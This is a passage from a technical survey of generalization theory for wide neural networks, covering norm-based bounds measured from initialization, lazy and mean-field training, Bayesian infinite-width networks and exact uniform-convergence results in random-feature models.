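The table compares the cases for one output and a cap on ‖V‖_F. In the rows with U⁰, the norm ‖U⁰‖₂ is also fixed.

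| Cap on hidden weights | What follows the hidden weights | Effect of width on the number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| ‖U‖₂ | ReLU | Proportional to h in high dimensions |
| ‖U‖₂ | Very smooth element-wise activation | None, but the number can be exponential in B² |
| ‖U‖_F | Any Lipschitz element-wise activation | None |
| ‖U − U⁰‖_F | Smooth element-wise activation | None |
| ‖U − U⁰‖_F | Any Lipschitz element-wise activation | Logarithmic |
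| ‖U‖_F | Lipschitz function of all units together | None, but the number can be exponential in B²/ε² |
| ‖U − U⁰‖_F | Lipschitz function of all units together | No finite number works for all widths |

### The path norm measured from initialization

Lei and Xie keep the general Lipschitz activation and replace the product of Frobenius norms with a smaller quantity, the path norm of the distance from initialization:

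κ = Σⱼ Σₖ |vₖⱼ| · ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖

Here vₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to output k. For one output, κ is the sum Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ from the previous section. Two uses of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, over the units and then over the c outputs, show that it can't be much larger than the product of norms:

κ ≤ √(Σⱼ (Σₖ|vₖⱼ|)²) · ‖U − U⁰‖_F ≤ √c · ‖V‖_F · ‖U − U⁰‖_F.

The path norm κ can be much smaller than the product of norms. In an example from Lei and Xie, the network has one output, all output weights are 1/√h, and only one hidden unit has moved, by a distance D. Then ‖V‖_F = 1 and the product of norms is D, but κ is D/√h, which is 100 times smaller with 10,000 hidden units.

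Trained networks probably gain much less. In the measurements of Neyshabur and colleagues, training spread the change over many units. If all units move equally far and the output weights are normally distributed, κ is 80 percent of the product for one output. The gap may be even smaller in practice, because the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its output weight, so units with large output weights tend to move further. κ equals the product when the distance each unit moves is exactly proportional to its output weight.

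For ReLU networks with ‖V‖_F ≤ b and ‖U − U⁰‖_F ≤ B, the complexity bound is

R(F) ≤ (b/n) · √(c · ΣⱼΣᵢ [⟨uⱼ⁰, xᵢ⟩]₊²) + κ · ((2 + √5)‖X‖_F + q‖X‖₂)/n.

Here κ is the largest path norm in the class, and X is the matrix of training inputs. The term before the plus sign is the initialization term. h appears explicitly only in the factor q. If κ has its largest possible value, bB, then q for a network with one output rises from 7.8 at 64 units to 11.5 at 262,144, while √h grows 64-fold.

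### Why only a logarithm remains

The proof for norms measured from zero rescales every ReLU unit to have incoming weights of length 1. This rescaling doesn't work for the change from initialization, [⟨uⱼ, x⟩]₊ − [⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩]₊, because that change is not proportional to the distance the weights move. If ⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩ is −1, for example, moving the weights far enough to raise it by 1 leaves the output at 0, but moving them twice as far in the same direction raises the output to 1. Each unit also has its own starting point, so it has its own class of possible changes.

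Lei and Xie get around this by sorting the units according to how far they moved.

1. Split the network into its initial features, weighted by V, and the changes from those features. The features are fixed, so the calculation for linear functions gives the initialization term.
2. Set a threshold a = κ/(b√(ch)). Units that moved no further than a contribute at most √5 · κ‖X‖_F/n in total. Adding them up produces a factor of √h, but the threshold is small enough to cancel it.
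3. For every other unit, divide the change in its output by the distance moved and multiply the output weight by the same distance. The new weights add up to at most κ. What remains is the best match that any single unit can achieve with its normalized change.
4. Sort these units into shells, with distances from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a, and so on up to B. Within a shell, the distances differ by at most a factor of 2. One can therefore divide by the shell's inner radius instead of the exact distance, at the cost of that factor. The average best match in each shell is then at most 2‖X‖_F/n.
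5. Take the best match over all shells, units, outputs and signs. The match in each shell rarely strays far from its average, so the best of M such matches exceeds the largest average by an amount proportional to √(ln M).

For one output, 262,144 units and κ = bB, the threshold is B/512 and the proof uses 10 shells. This makes M about 5.2 million, but ln M is only 15.5. The logarithm appears in the bound because the choice of best unit can depend on the random signs.

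To apply the bound to a trained network, Lei and Xie use lists of caps for only three numbers: ‖V‖_F, ‖U − U⁰‖_F and κ. The lists add logarithms of the norms to the confidence term, but no term like √(h/n).

### The lower bound

For one output and the ReLU, Lei and Xie also prove that

R(F) ≥ b(B − r₀)‖X‖_F/(4√2 · n) + b · √(ΣⱼΣᵢ [⟨uⱼ⁰, xᵢ⟩]₊²)/(2√2 · n),

provided that B is at least r₀, the length of the shortest initial weight vector of any hidden unit. The proof looks at two small parts of the class. In one, the unit with the shortest initial vector gets all the output weight. It can move to zero and then a further distance B − r₀ in any direction, which makes it about half as expressive as a linear function. In the other, the hidden weights stay where they started and only V varies. The full class is at least as complex as either part, and so at least as complex as their average.

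When B is well above r₀, the upper and lower bounds match up to a logarithm. The abstract claims a match up to a constant, but the factor q in the upper bound does not appear in the lower one. With an initial variance of 2/d, r₀ is roughly 1.3 to 1.4. Lei and Xie call the condition on B mild because it involves only one unit. But if the whole hidden layer moves less than r₀, the theorem does not apply, and its proof shows only that the initialization term is necessary.

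### A bound below 1, but not a falling one

The experiments use the two-class problems described earlier. The MNIST task has 13,007 training images, 6,742 of the digit 1 and 6,265 of the digit 7. The CIFAR-10 task has 5,000 images of airplanes and 5,000 of automobiles. Each input has 1,024 numbers, and the widest MNIST network has 262,144 units. That network therefore has about 268 million hidden weights, or more than 20,000 per training image.

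With all constants included, the new bound stays below 1 at every width on both tasks, and Lei and Xie report that it depends only minimally on width. On MNIST, they find that the path norm measured from initialization is much smaller than the one measured from zero and hardly changes with width. The competing curve for Magen and Shamir's bound needs some caution because the bound does not apply to ReLU networks, and the comparison includes it by leaving out the smoothness parameter.

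A flat bound means that extra units do not weaken the guarantee, but it does not explain why wider networks would make fewer errors. For fixed norms, the formula still rises slowly with h.

The tasks are also easy, and training was short, so the weights did not have to move far. A value below 1 is a weak guarantee for two classes, since always answering "1" would be wrong on only 48 percent of the MNIST training images. The bound also covers only the generalization gap, so one must add the training loss to it.

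### Does the initialization term grow?

Lei and Xie write that their measurements support their claim that the initial features do not grow with width. As shown in the previous section, the claim is true for an initial variance of 2/h but not for 2/d, and they do not state which variance they used in the experiments.

The difference matters at these widths. The table gives the full bound for the MNIST task, using the largest possible value of ‖X‖₂ and invented norms that are the same at every width (‖V‖_F = √2, ‖U − U⁰‖_F = 1 and κ = 1). The confidence term adds 0.06 for δ = 0.01.

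| Width | Path-norm term | Initialization term, variance 2/d | Initialization term, variance 2/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 262,144 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

Both layers used Kaiming initialization. If both set the variance by the number of outputs, the output weights would have a variance of 2, because there is only one output. ‖V‖_F would then start at 724 in the widest network, and the initialization term would be about 13, too large for the reported bound, which is below 1. Setting the variance by the number of inputs, the default in PyTorch's Kaiming function, gives the hidden weights a variance of 2/d and ‖V‖_F a starting value of √2. The initialization term therefore probably grew like √h in these experiments.

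Given this, the total could be below 1 in the widest network only if the path norm there was well below 1. The bound would also soon exceed 1 as width increased further. At 524,288 units, the initialization term alone would be 0.96, and the other terms would bring the total above 1 whatever the path norm.

The lower bound contains the same initialization term up to a constant, so a better proof for this class cannot remove the growth, though a different class might avoid it. If one also measured the output weights from their initial values, the initial network would be a single fixed function, which adds nothing to the complexity. The initialization term would then contain ‖V − V⁰‖_F instead of ‖V‖_F, and with variance 2/d it would stay bounded if that distance shrank at least as fast as 1/√h.

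## Why training moves the weights of wide networks so little

Bounds that depend on how far the hidden weights move from their initial values stay flat or fall with width only if training leaves those weights close to where they started. The theorems do not explain why training would do this, but the main reason is that very small changes in many units of a wide network add up to a large change in the output.

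### How small changes add up

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a two-layer network with one output,

f(x) = (1/√h) · Σⱼ aⱼ[⟨uⱼ, x⟩]₊

in which each aⱼ is a random sign that never changes. The output weights therefore have size 1/√h, and ‖V‖_F = 1. The hidden weights start as normal random numbers with standard deviation σ. All inputs have norm 1, and gradient descent on the squared loss trains only the hidden weights.

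Suppose the output on one input x has to rise by 1. About half of the hidden units are active on x, meaning that ⟨uⱼ, x⟩ is positive. If each active unit moves a distance r along x, in whichever direction raises the output, it contributes r/√h. Together the h/2 active units contribute r√h/2, so r has to be 2/√h. The Frobenius distance is then

√(h/2) · 2/√h = √2

at every width. With 100 hidden units, each active unit moves 0.2. With 10,000, each moves 0.02, and the total distance is the same.

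The units' contributions to the output mostly cancel in an untrained network, but training moves all the units in directions that reduce the loss, so their changes add up. Gradient descent spreads the change across all the units because each unit's gradient contains the same factor 1/√h, from its output weight.

Such small movements also keep the network almost linear in its weights. A unit can switch between active and inactive on x only if ⟨uⱼ, x⟩ started within r of zero, which is true of a share of at most about 0.8r/σ of the units. Treating such a unit as linear causes an error of at most r/√h in the output. The total error is therefore at most about

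h · (0.8r/σ) · (r/√h) = 0.8r²√h/σ.

With r = 2/√h and σ = 1, this is 0.32 at 100 units and 0.032 at 10,000. In this regime, called lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model on features that its random initial weights determine.

### The distance as a kernel quantity

With many training examples, the distance the weights move depends on how the examples interact. Arora and colleagues calculate this distance for the linearized network when its output starts at zero.

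1. Fix the set of examples on which each unit is active. The feature vector of input xᵢ then has a block of d numbers for each unit: aⱼxᵢ/√h if the unit is active on xᵢ, and zeros otherwise.
2. The Gram matrix K of these features has entries Kᵢₖ = ⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩ × (share of hidden units active on both inputs).
3. A gradient step of size η multiplies the vector of remaining errors by I − ηK. After t steps, the errors are (I − ηK)ᵗy, where y is the vector of labels.
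4. Each step changes the weights by η times the feature vectors, weighted by the remaining errors. Adding up all the steps gives the feature vectors weighted by K⁻¹y, and the squared length of that sum is yᵀK⁻¹y.

This is the minimum-norm formula from the section on smaller weights, applied to different features. Gradient descent therefore finds the exact fit closest to the initial weights, even without a penalty on that distance.

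As h grows, the share of units active on both inputs approaches a probability that depends only on the angle θ between them. The matrix K approaches

K∞ with entries cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π),

and the distance approaches √(yᵀK∞⁻¹y). The function that gives these entries is the neural tangent kernel of the hidden layer.

For the two inputs used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the diagonal entries of K∞ are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.211. With labels 1 and −1, the limiting distance is √(2/(0.5 − 0.211)) ≈ 2.63. If both labels are 1, the distance falls to √(2/(0.5 + 0.211)) ≈ 1.68, because moving the weights to raise the output on one input also raises it on the other.

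‖V‖_F stays at 1 and the distance approaches a constant, so the distance terms in the earlier bounds level off as width grows. This is the borderline case in which unit capacity and unit impact both shrink like 1/√h. Neyshabur and colleagues measured a faster decline in their trained networks, so further explanation is needed for why their bound falls with width.

### Why the distance might still fall

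One candidate is the randomness of the features. At finite width, K is an average of h random matrices, one for each unit, and yᵀK⁻¹y is a convex function of K. The matrix for h + 1 units is also the average of the h + 1 matrices obtained by leaving out one unit at a time. By convexity, the squared distance, averaged over initializations, therefore cannot rise when a unit is added, and it is never below its limit. (A tiny constant added to the diagonal of K keeps the average finite in the rare draws where K has no inverse.)

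In the two-point example this effect is tiny. The average distance exceeds its limit by about 0.016 at 64 units, while the distance varies by about 0.12 from one random initialization to another. With more examples the effect can be large in narrow networks. K has no inverse when hd is below n, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than 17 units. But once the average excess is small, it shrinks like 1/h, so it probably explains little of the fall among the widest networks.

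Random initial outputs have a different effect. Training has to cancel them as well as fit the labels, and this part of the distance does not shrink with width. With σ = 1, it raises the typical distance in the two-point example from 2.63 to about 2.94. Arora and colleagues make it small by choosing a small σ. For the full network, they prove that the distance is at most

√(yᵀK∞⁻¹y) + O(nσ/(λδ)) + (a polynomial in n, 1/λ and 1/δ)/(h^(1/4)√σ)

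where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K∞ and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The last term falls with width, by a factor of 4.8 between 64 and 32,768 units. However, this is only an upper limit, so it permits a falling distance without predicting one, and the theorem applies only to enormous widths.

A stronger candidate is that Neyshabur and colleagues trained both layers with the same step size. Let the hidden weights start with variance 2/d and the output weights with variance 2/h, and consider one input of norm 1. In the linearized network, the effect of a gradient step on the output has two parts:

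- Through the hidden weights, it is proportional to the sum of vⱼ² over the active units, which is about 1.
- Through the output weights, it is proportional to the sum of [⟨uⱼ, x⟩]₊² over all units, which is about h/d.

The output layer therefore accounts for more of the change in the network's output as the network gets wider. To change the output by 1, the hidden weights move a distance of 1/(1 + h/d). For CIFAR-10 inputs, this distance is 0.98 at 64 units, 0.50 at 3,072 and 0.09 at 32,768.

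This calculation predicts that the distance the hidden weights move keeps falling through the widest networks. It also predicts faster training, which Neyshabur and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, the calculation is linearized and covers only one example. In their narrow networks, the trained hidden weights were almost orthogonal to the initial ones, which is far from lazy training. If the calculation is right for the wide networks, the distance falls partly because learning shifts to the output layer. A bound has to account for that shift in its initial-weight term, which grows like √h with this initialization.

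### Guarantees for gradient descent

The distance calculation leads to guarantees that cover both training and generalization. Arora and colleagues first show that gradient descent reaches zero training error while staying within the distance above. They then bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks within a distance B of the initial weights by B/√(2n), plus terms that vanish with width. One of those terms is proportional to r²√h/σ, the error from units that switch. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output, the expected loss on new data is then at most

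√(2yᵀK∞⁻¹y/n) + O(√(ln(n/(λδ))/n)).

The main term depends only on the data, so one can compute it without training a network. For random labels, yᵀK∞⁻¹y is at least 2n on average, because the diagonal entries of K∞ are 1/2. The main term is therefore typically 2 or more, which makes the bound vacuous. If the labels are a linear function of the input with a weight vector of length 1, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance is at most 3, so the main term is at most 0.042 with 10,000 examples. When Arora and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the main term rose along with the test error.

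The formula does not contain the width h, so the guarantee is the same at every width where it applies. But the theorem requires a width polynomial in n, 1/λ and 1/δ, and the convergence result it builds on alone requires more than n⁶ units. With 10,000 examples, n⁶ is 10²⁴. The step size must also be at most of order λ/n².

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, reduce the required width by using the logistic loss and assuming that the infinite-width features separate the two classes with a margin τ. They use the same kind of network with σ = 1. The key step is to bound the sum of the average loss derivatives over all training steps. Each unit moves at most this sum times the step size, divided by √h, so the bound on its movement does not grow with the number of steps.

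For a target training loss ε, define

S = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε).

The required width is 65,536 · S²/τ⁸, and any constant step size up to 1 is allowed. The test error is then at most

2ε + 16S/(τ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The required width now grows only with powers of logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, but the constants are large and the width still depends strongly on τ. Since a unit is active on half of all inputs, τ cannot exceed 1/2. Even at τ = 1/2, with n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 2.2 billion hidden units, and its middle term is 7.4.

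*Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018) compares the trained network with an unknown smaller network with smooth activations. If that target network has expected loss OPT, stochastic gradient descent on a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network reaches an average expected loss of at most OPT + ε. The required width is polynomial in 1/ε and in a measure of the target's complexity, while the required number of examples depends on the width only through logarithms.

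Extra width can improve the guarantee here because a wider network can compete with larger targets and more complex activations, which may lower OPT. As with the error terms of order 1/h in an earlier section, the gain comes from fitting the data better. But more complex targets need more examples, so for a fixed sample the improvement eventually stops.

Two papers by Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu extend the lazy picture to deep ReLU networks with L layers. Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, fix the output weights at ±1. For all weights within a Frobenius distance D of their initial values in each layer, they bound the test error by a training term plus a constant times

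LD√(h/n) + L⁴√(h ln h) · D^(4/3).

With output weights of size 1, the natural distance is D = R/√h for some constant R. The first term becomes LR/√n, which does not depend on h. The second becomes L⁴R^(4/3)√(ln h)/h^(1/6), which falls as width grows because the network becomes closer to linear. It falls very slowly, shrinking only about sevenfold between a million and a trillion units. To reach a classification error of ε on suitably separated data, the guarantee for gradient descent requires a width of order ε⁻¹⁴ and on the order of ε⁻⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, with a properly chosen step size. For ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁴ units per layer and 10,000 examples before constants.

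*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) bounds the error of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent without bounding the whole class. Training uses each example once, so the loss on each example before the network updates on it measures performance on new data. The average of these losses can therefore be used to bound the expected error of a network picked at random from the training run. That error is at most four times the training loss of the best linear model on the initial features, plus terms of order LR/√n and √(ln(1/δ)/n). R limits the size of the linear model's weights, so a larger R makes the data easier to fit but increases the LR/√n term.

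The table compares the conditions, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Guarantee | Required width | Bound or result | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Polynomial in n, 1/λ and 1/δ, above n⁶ | √(2yᵀK∞⁻¹y/n) | At most λ/n² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | 1/τ⁸ times powers of logarithms | 1/(τ²√n) | Any constant up to 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Polynomial in 1/ε and target complexity | OPT + ε | 1/(εch) |
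| Cao and Gu, gradient descent | ε⁻¹⁴ | Error ε from ε⁻⁴ examples | Properly chosen |
| Cao and Gu, stochastic gradient descent | n⁷ times a polynomial in R and L | Loss of best linear model + LR/√n | R/(h√n) |

### Can these guarantees compare widths?

Nagarajan and Kolter object to using such results to explain the effect of width. They point out that an early analysis by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang requires a small learning rate and a large batch, so its bound cannot describe what happens when only the width or the sample size changes. They add that the analysis by Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a learning rate inversely proportional to width. But researchers usually keep the learning rate fixed in experiments on width.

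The strength of this objection depends partly on how the network is written. Allen-Zhu and colleagues start the hidden weights with variance 1/h and give the output weights a variance that does not shrink with h. Multiplying each unit's incoming weights by √h and dividing its outgoing weights by √h leaves the function unchanged and gives output weights of size 1/√h, as in the network of Arora and colleagues. Gradient descent on the original hidden weights with step size η is then the same as gradient descent on the rescaled ones with step size ηh, so a step size proportional to 1/h for the original weights becomes a constant step size for the rescaled ones.

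Ji and Telgarsky's theorem uses the second form and allows the same constant step size at every width above a minimum, which is in the billions. So it permits the comparison that Nagarajan and Kolter ask for, but its bound is the same at all those widths.

The objection is harder to avoid when training changes both layers. With the initialization used above, the effect of a gradient step through the output weights grows in proportion to h/d. Under the squared loss, a fixed step size therefore overshoots once the network is wide enough, and training diverges. The lazy theory requires a smaller step size for wider networks, but Neyshabur and colleagues used the same step size for all widths in their experiments.

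### Mean-field scaling

Lazy training probably describes only part of what practical networks do. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which a residual network reached 96 percent accuracy and an infinitely wide tangent-kernel model reached 77 percent.

A problem constructed by Wei and colleagues shows a similar gap in theory. Four hidden units can solve it, but kernel methods need about d² examples. Ji and Telgarsky show that τ is at least 1/(60d) on a rescaled version, so about d² examples are also enough for the kernel. They also show that when a network has fewer than about √d/4 units, its initial features often cannot separate even four of the points. Widening the network removes that obstacle, but in the lazy regime it cannot reduce the number of examples needed below about d².

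Mean-field scaling replaces the factor 1/√h in front of the network with 1/h. To raise the output by 1, the h/2 active units must now each move a distance of about 2, regardless of h. This distance is comparable to the size of their initial inputs, so many units switch between active and inactive, and the features change. Each unit's gradient is of order 1/h, so moving the units this far in a fixed number of steps requires a step size proportional to h.

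The table gives the order of magnitude of each quantity for one input of norm 1 and σ = 1.

| Quantity | Factor 1/√h | Factor 1/h |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained output | 1 | 1/√h |
| Distance one unit moves | 1/√h | 1 |
| ‖U − U⁰‖_F | 1 | √h |
| ‖V‖_F | 1 | 1/√h |
| Distance term, Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ | 1 | 1 |
| Initial-weight term, Σⱼ αⱼ\|⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩\| | √h | 1 |

Under mean-field scaling, the distance from initialization grows like √h, but the distance term in the bound stays constant because the output weights shrink at the same rate. The initial-weight term also stays constant, unlike in the lazy case. A small distance from initialization is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a bound that does not grow with width.

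The calculation does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a good solution. Mean-field theory describes the training of infinitely wide two-layer networks as the movement of a distribution of hidden units. Arora and colleagues considered it unclear whether this description could explain gradient descent on finite networks.

### Bayesian networks of infinite width

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, answer a related question using Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. Their learner starts from a normal prior over all the weights. It then draws a network with probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−hβL̂), where L̂ is the squared error on the training data and β sets how strongly the fit counts. The factor h keeps the data's influence on each unit from fading as the network gets wider.

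They measure the difficulty of a target function by its reduced entropy,

s = −(1/h) · ln(prior probability that the squared error is at most ε), as h → ∞.

If s is 2, for example, a random network with 100 units has a probability of roughly e⁻²⁰⁰ of being accurate. The probability falls exponentially with width, so its negative logarithm stays at about 2 per unit.

The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth with mean-field scaling of the output, and inputs drawn uniformly from the strings of d signs, each +1 or −1. For a family of targets, one for each d, three statements are equivalent:

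- The infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the target from a number of examples polynomial in d.
- A Bayesian network of some polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with a small squared error.

All three hold exactly when the reduced entropy is polynomial in d. Good generalization at polynomial width therefore carries over to infinite width, and vice versa.

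Vaintrob and Hänni build a wide network from a small one by replacing each of the small network's W units per layer with a large group of units that have nearly the same weights. The averages that the next layer receives hardly change, so the output hardly changes either. For each unit in the wide network, only about d + W + 1 combinations of weights need to be close to prescribed values, and the rest can stay random. The penalty per unit for departing from the prior is therefore polynomial in d and W, at any width.

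The other direction requires approximating an infinitely wide network with a small one. Each hidden layer has a kernel whose eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. The proof samples a polynomial number of units and preserves their behaviour along the directions with large eigenvalues. It replaces everything else with fresh random noise from the prior, which barely changes the output. The small network agrees with the infinite one to within a chosen tolerance on every input, so an ordinary uniform-convergence bound for small networks applies to both.

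Under standard scaling, the Bayesian learner becomes a kernel method at infinite width, so its features do not depend on the labels. It can therefore lose the ability to learn some functions efficiently. Vaintrob and Hänni cite earlier proofs that such methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, which are products of some of the input signs.

A counting argument shows how poorly kernel methods can approximate parities, which are products of input signs. With 30 input signs, there are about 155 million different products of 15 of them, all uncorrelated with one another. A kernel method trained on a million inputs can produce only combinations of a million functions that don't depend on the labels. On average, these combinations can account for less than 1 percent of the variance of one of the parities. A two-layer network can compute one with about 16 hidden units,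 because the product depends only on how many of the 15 signs are negative.

The setting differs from gradient training, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms find the Bayesian solution. The theorem requires a bounded activation, which excludes the ReLU, and it concerns the number of training examples, not computing time. The exponents of the polynomials also grow with depth, so the infinite network may need many more examples than the small one. The result rules out a collapse at infinite width, but it does not predict that test error falls as units are added.

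## Random-feature models, where the bounds can be computed exactly

In a random-feature model, the hidden weights keep their random initial values, so the linear picture of lazy training is exact. With one output, the model is

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ[⟨uⱼ⁰, x⟩]₊

and training chooses only the output weights v. The width h is the number of features. Once h exceeds the number of training examples n, many choices of v usually fit the data exactly. A function that does so is called an interpolator. As in the lazy case, gradient descent on the squared loss finds the one closest to its starting point. From v = 0, that is the minimum-norm interpolator.

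Because the model is linear in v, theorists can calculate exactly both its test error and the largest gap between training and test error over a class of functions. A wrong trend in the bound therefore can't come from a loose proof, as it could in earlier sections.

### The error peak and the falling norm

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted random-feature models to 10,000 MNIST digits, using random waves as features instead of ReLU units. As they added features, the test error fell, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the error fell again, to below the lowest error of any smaller model. The norm of the output weights was also largest at the peak and fell afterwards. The curves had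 the same shape on four other datasets of images, speech and text.

The peak arises because a model with n features has only one way to fit n examples, and features that barely vary in the data need huge weights to contribute to the fit. Adding features gives the model other ways to fit the examples, so the smallest possible norm falls, as the nesting argument predicts. With ten data points and random ReLU features, Belkin and colleagues found a norm of about 695 for 40 features and 159 for 4,000. They multiplied the norm by √h, where h is the number of features, so the fall is not just the result of splitting the same weights among more features.

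A simplified case gives exact numbers. Let the features be independent normal random numbers with variance 1/h, and let the labels be pure noise with variance 1. The minimum-norm interpolator has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, as in the two-point example, and for normal features the average of K⁻¹ is h/(h − n − 1) times the identity matrix. The average squared norm and test error are therefore

nh/(h − n − 1) and (h − 1)/(h − n − 1).

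For n = 100, this gives:

| Features | Average squared norm | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,222 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 202 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1.01 |

The labels are independent of the inputs, so the best possible prediction is zero, with an error of 1. With enough extra features, fitting the noise raises the test error only slightly above this minimum. The test error and the squared norm both approach their limits at a rate proportional to 1/h, and the test error is a linear function of the squared norm.

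In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that test error also rises almost linearly with the norm in more realistic random-feature models, past the peak and with little regularization. Both fall as features are added, so a plot of error against norm has no second descent. However, the norm alone does not determine the error, because a model with fewer features than examples can have the same norm as a much wider one but a higher test error.

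Trained two-layer networks can show the peak too. On 4,000 MNIST digits, Belkin and colleagues found it at only about 50 hidden units, where the network has about 40,000 weights, the number of examples times the number of classes. They note that the peak covers a narrow range of network sizes and that early stopping can hide it, so experimenters can easily miss it and see only a steady improvement with width.

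### Two exact bounds and the true error

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, calculated how far uniform convergence is from the truth in this model. Their inputs and hidden weights are random vectors of length √d, and the labels are a linear function of the input plus noise with variance σ². They compare three quantities, all measured in squared error:

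- U is the largest value of test error minus training error over all output weights in a norm ball.
- T is the largest test error over the interpolators in the same ball.
- R is the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator.

The ball contains all v with (h/d)‖v‖² ≤ A. The factor h/d compensates for the growing number of features, as √h does for Belkin and colleagues. The bounds apply to the minimum-norm interpolator only if the ball contains it, so Yang and colleagues set A to a fixed multiple, above 1, of that interpolator's value of (h/d)‖v‖². They use 1.5 in their plots, which allows norms up to 22 percent above the minimum. By construction, R ≤ T ≤ U. If the multiple were 1, the ball would contain only one interpolator, so T would equal R.

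Finding U or T means maximizing a quadratic function of h weights inside a ball. Such problems are usually hard, but this one has only one quadratic constraint, so duality turns it into a minimization over a single number. That minimization depends on large random matrices. As h, n and d grow in fixed proportions, the relevant properties of these matrices converge to fixed values, which give explicit formulas for all three quantities. The proof relies on two technical assumptions about the matrices that Yang and colleagues believe but do not prove.

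### All three fall with width

To isolate the effect of width, Yang and colleagues fix n at 1.5d and the noise variance at 0.1, then increase the number of features. U, T, R and the smallest value of (h/d)‖v‖² each fall towards a limit. The distance from the limit is proportional to 1/h, so doubling the number of features halves it. Yang and colleagues infer these rates from numerical values of the exact formulas and do not derive them algebraically.

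So uniform convergence correctly predicts the effect of width here, even with the crude bound U. The bound for linear functions depends on the norm of the weights times the size of the feature vector, which grows like √h. This product is therefore proportional to √h · ‖v‖, the same combination that defines the ball. As with the trained two-layer networks, the bound falls because the norm of the solution, which sets the cap, falls as width increases.

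### Noise separates the bounds

The three quantities differ much more in size than in how they change with width. The table shows how each changes with n/d, the number of examples per input dimension, when the number of features is infinite. For noisy labels, the last three rows give the excess over σ², the error that no predictor can avoid.

| Quantity | Labels without noise | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
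| Smallest (h/d)‖v‖² that fits the data | Constant | Grows like n/d |
| U, all functions in the ball | Falls like 1/√(n/d) | Grows like √(n/d) |
| T, interpolators in the ball | Falls like 1/(n/d) | Constant |
| R, minimum-norm interpolator | Falls like 1/(n/d)² | Falls like 1/(n/d) |

Without noise, a hundred times as much data lowers U by a factor of 10, T by 100 and R by 10,000. Both bounds improve with more data, but they understate its benefit. With noise, the same increase makes U ten times as large and leaves T unchanged, while the excess error of the actual solution falls by a factor of 100.

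U grows with the sample size n because fitting each noisy label requires some additional norm. A therefore grows in proportion to n, and U is roughly proportional to A/√n, so U grows roughly as √n. Larger samples thus make the bound worse without limit, even though they improve the predictor. At any fixed sample size, U still falls as features are added.

T stays finite but does not approach σ². Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that this is expected when the ball is larger than the minimum by a fixed factor. Their argument suggests that if the ball allows squared norms up to 1.5 times the smallest, the error is about 1.5σ², however large the sample. They leave open whether the excess would vanish as the factor approaches 1.

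### Why it helps to consider only interpolators

The restriction to interpolators comes from *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020). The paper studies linear regression in which a few "signal" coordinates determine the label, apart from noise, and a huge number of "junk" coordinates are irrelevant. Each junk coordinate is tiny, but their variances add up to λ. The junk coordinates let the model fit the noise in the training labels, but on a new input their contributions almost cancel, so they barely affect the prediction. If λ is small compared with n, the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator approaches σ², the best possible value.

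Suppose n = 10,000, λ = 100 and σ² = 1. The squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator is about σ²n/λ = 100. A norm ball large enough to contain it also contains weight vectors that put all of this norm into one direction. In the worst direction, the variance of the training inputs differs from the true variance by an amount of order √(λ/n) = 0.1. The gap between training and test error can therefore be of order 0.1 × 100 = 10, and it grows without limit as n/λ increases. Zhou and colleagues prove this for the absolute gap and expect it to hold for test error minus training error as well. In the random-feature model, U measures this one-sided gap, and it diverges.

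Now consider only the interpolators.

1. Any two interpolators give the same outputs on the training inputs, so they differ by a vector z with output zero on all of them. The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is perpendicular to every such z.
2. By Pythagoras, ‖ŵ + z‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖². Inside a ball of radius B, the squared length of z is therefore at most B² − ‖ŵ‖². Most of the norm is already committed to fitting the data.
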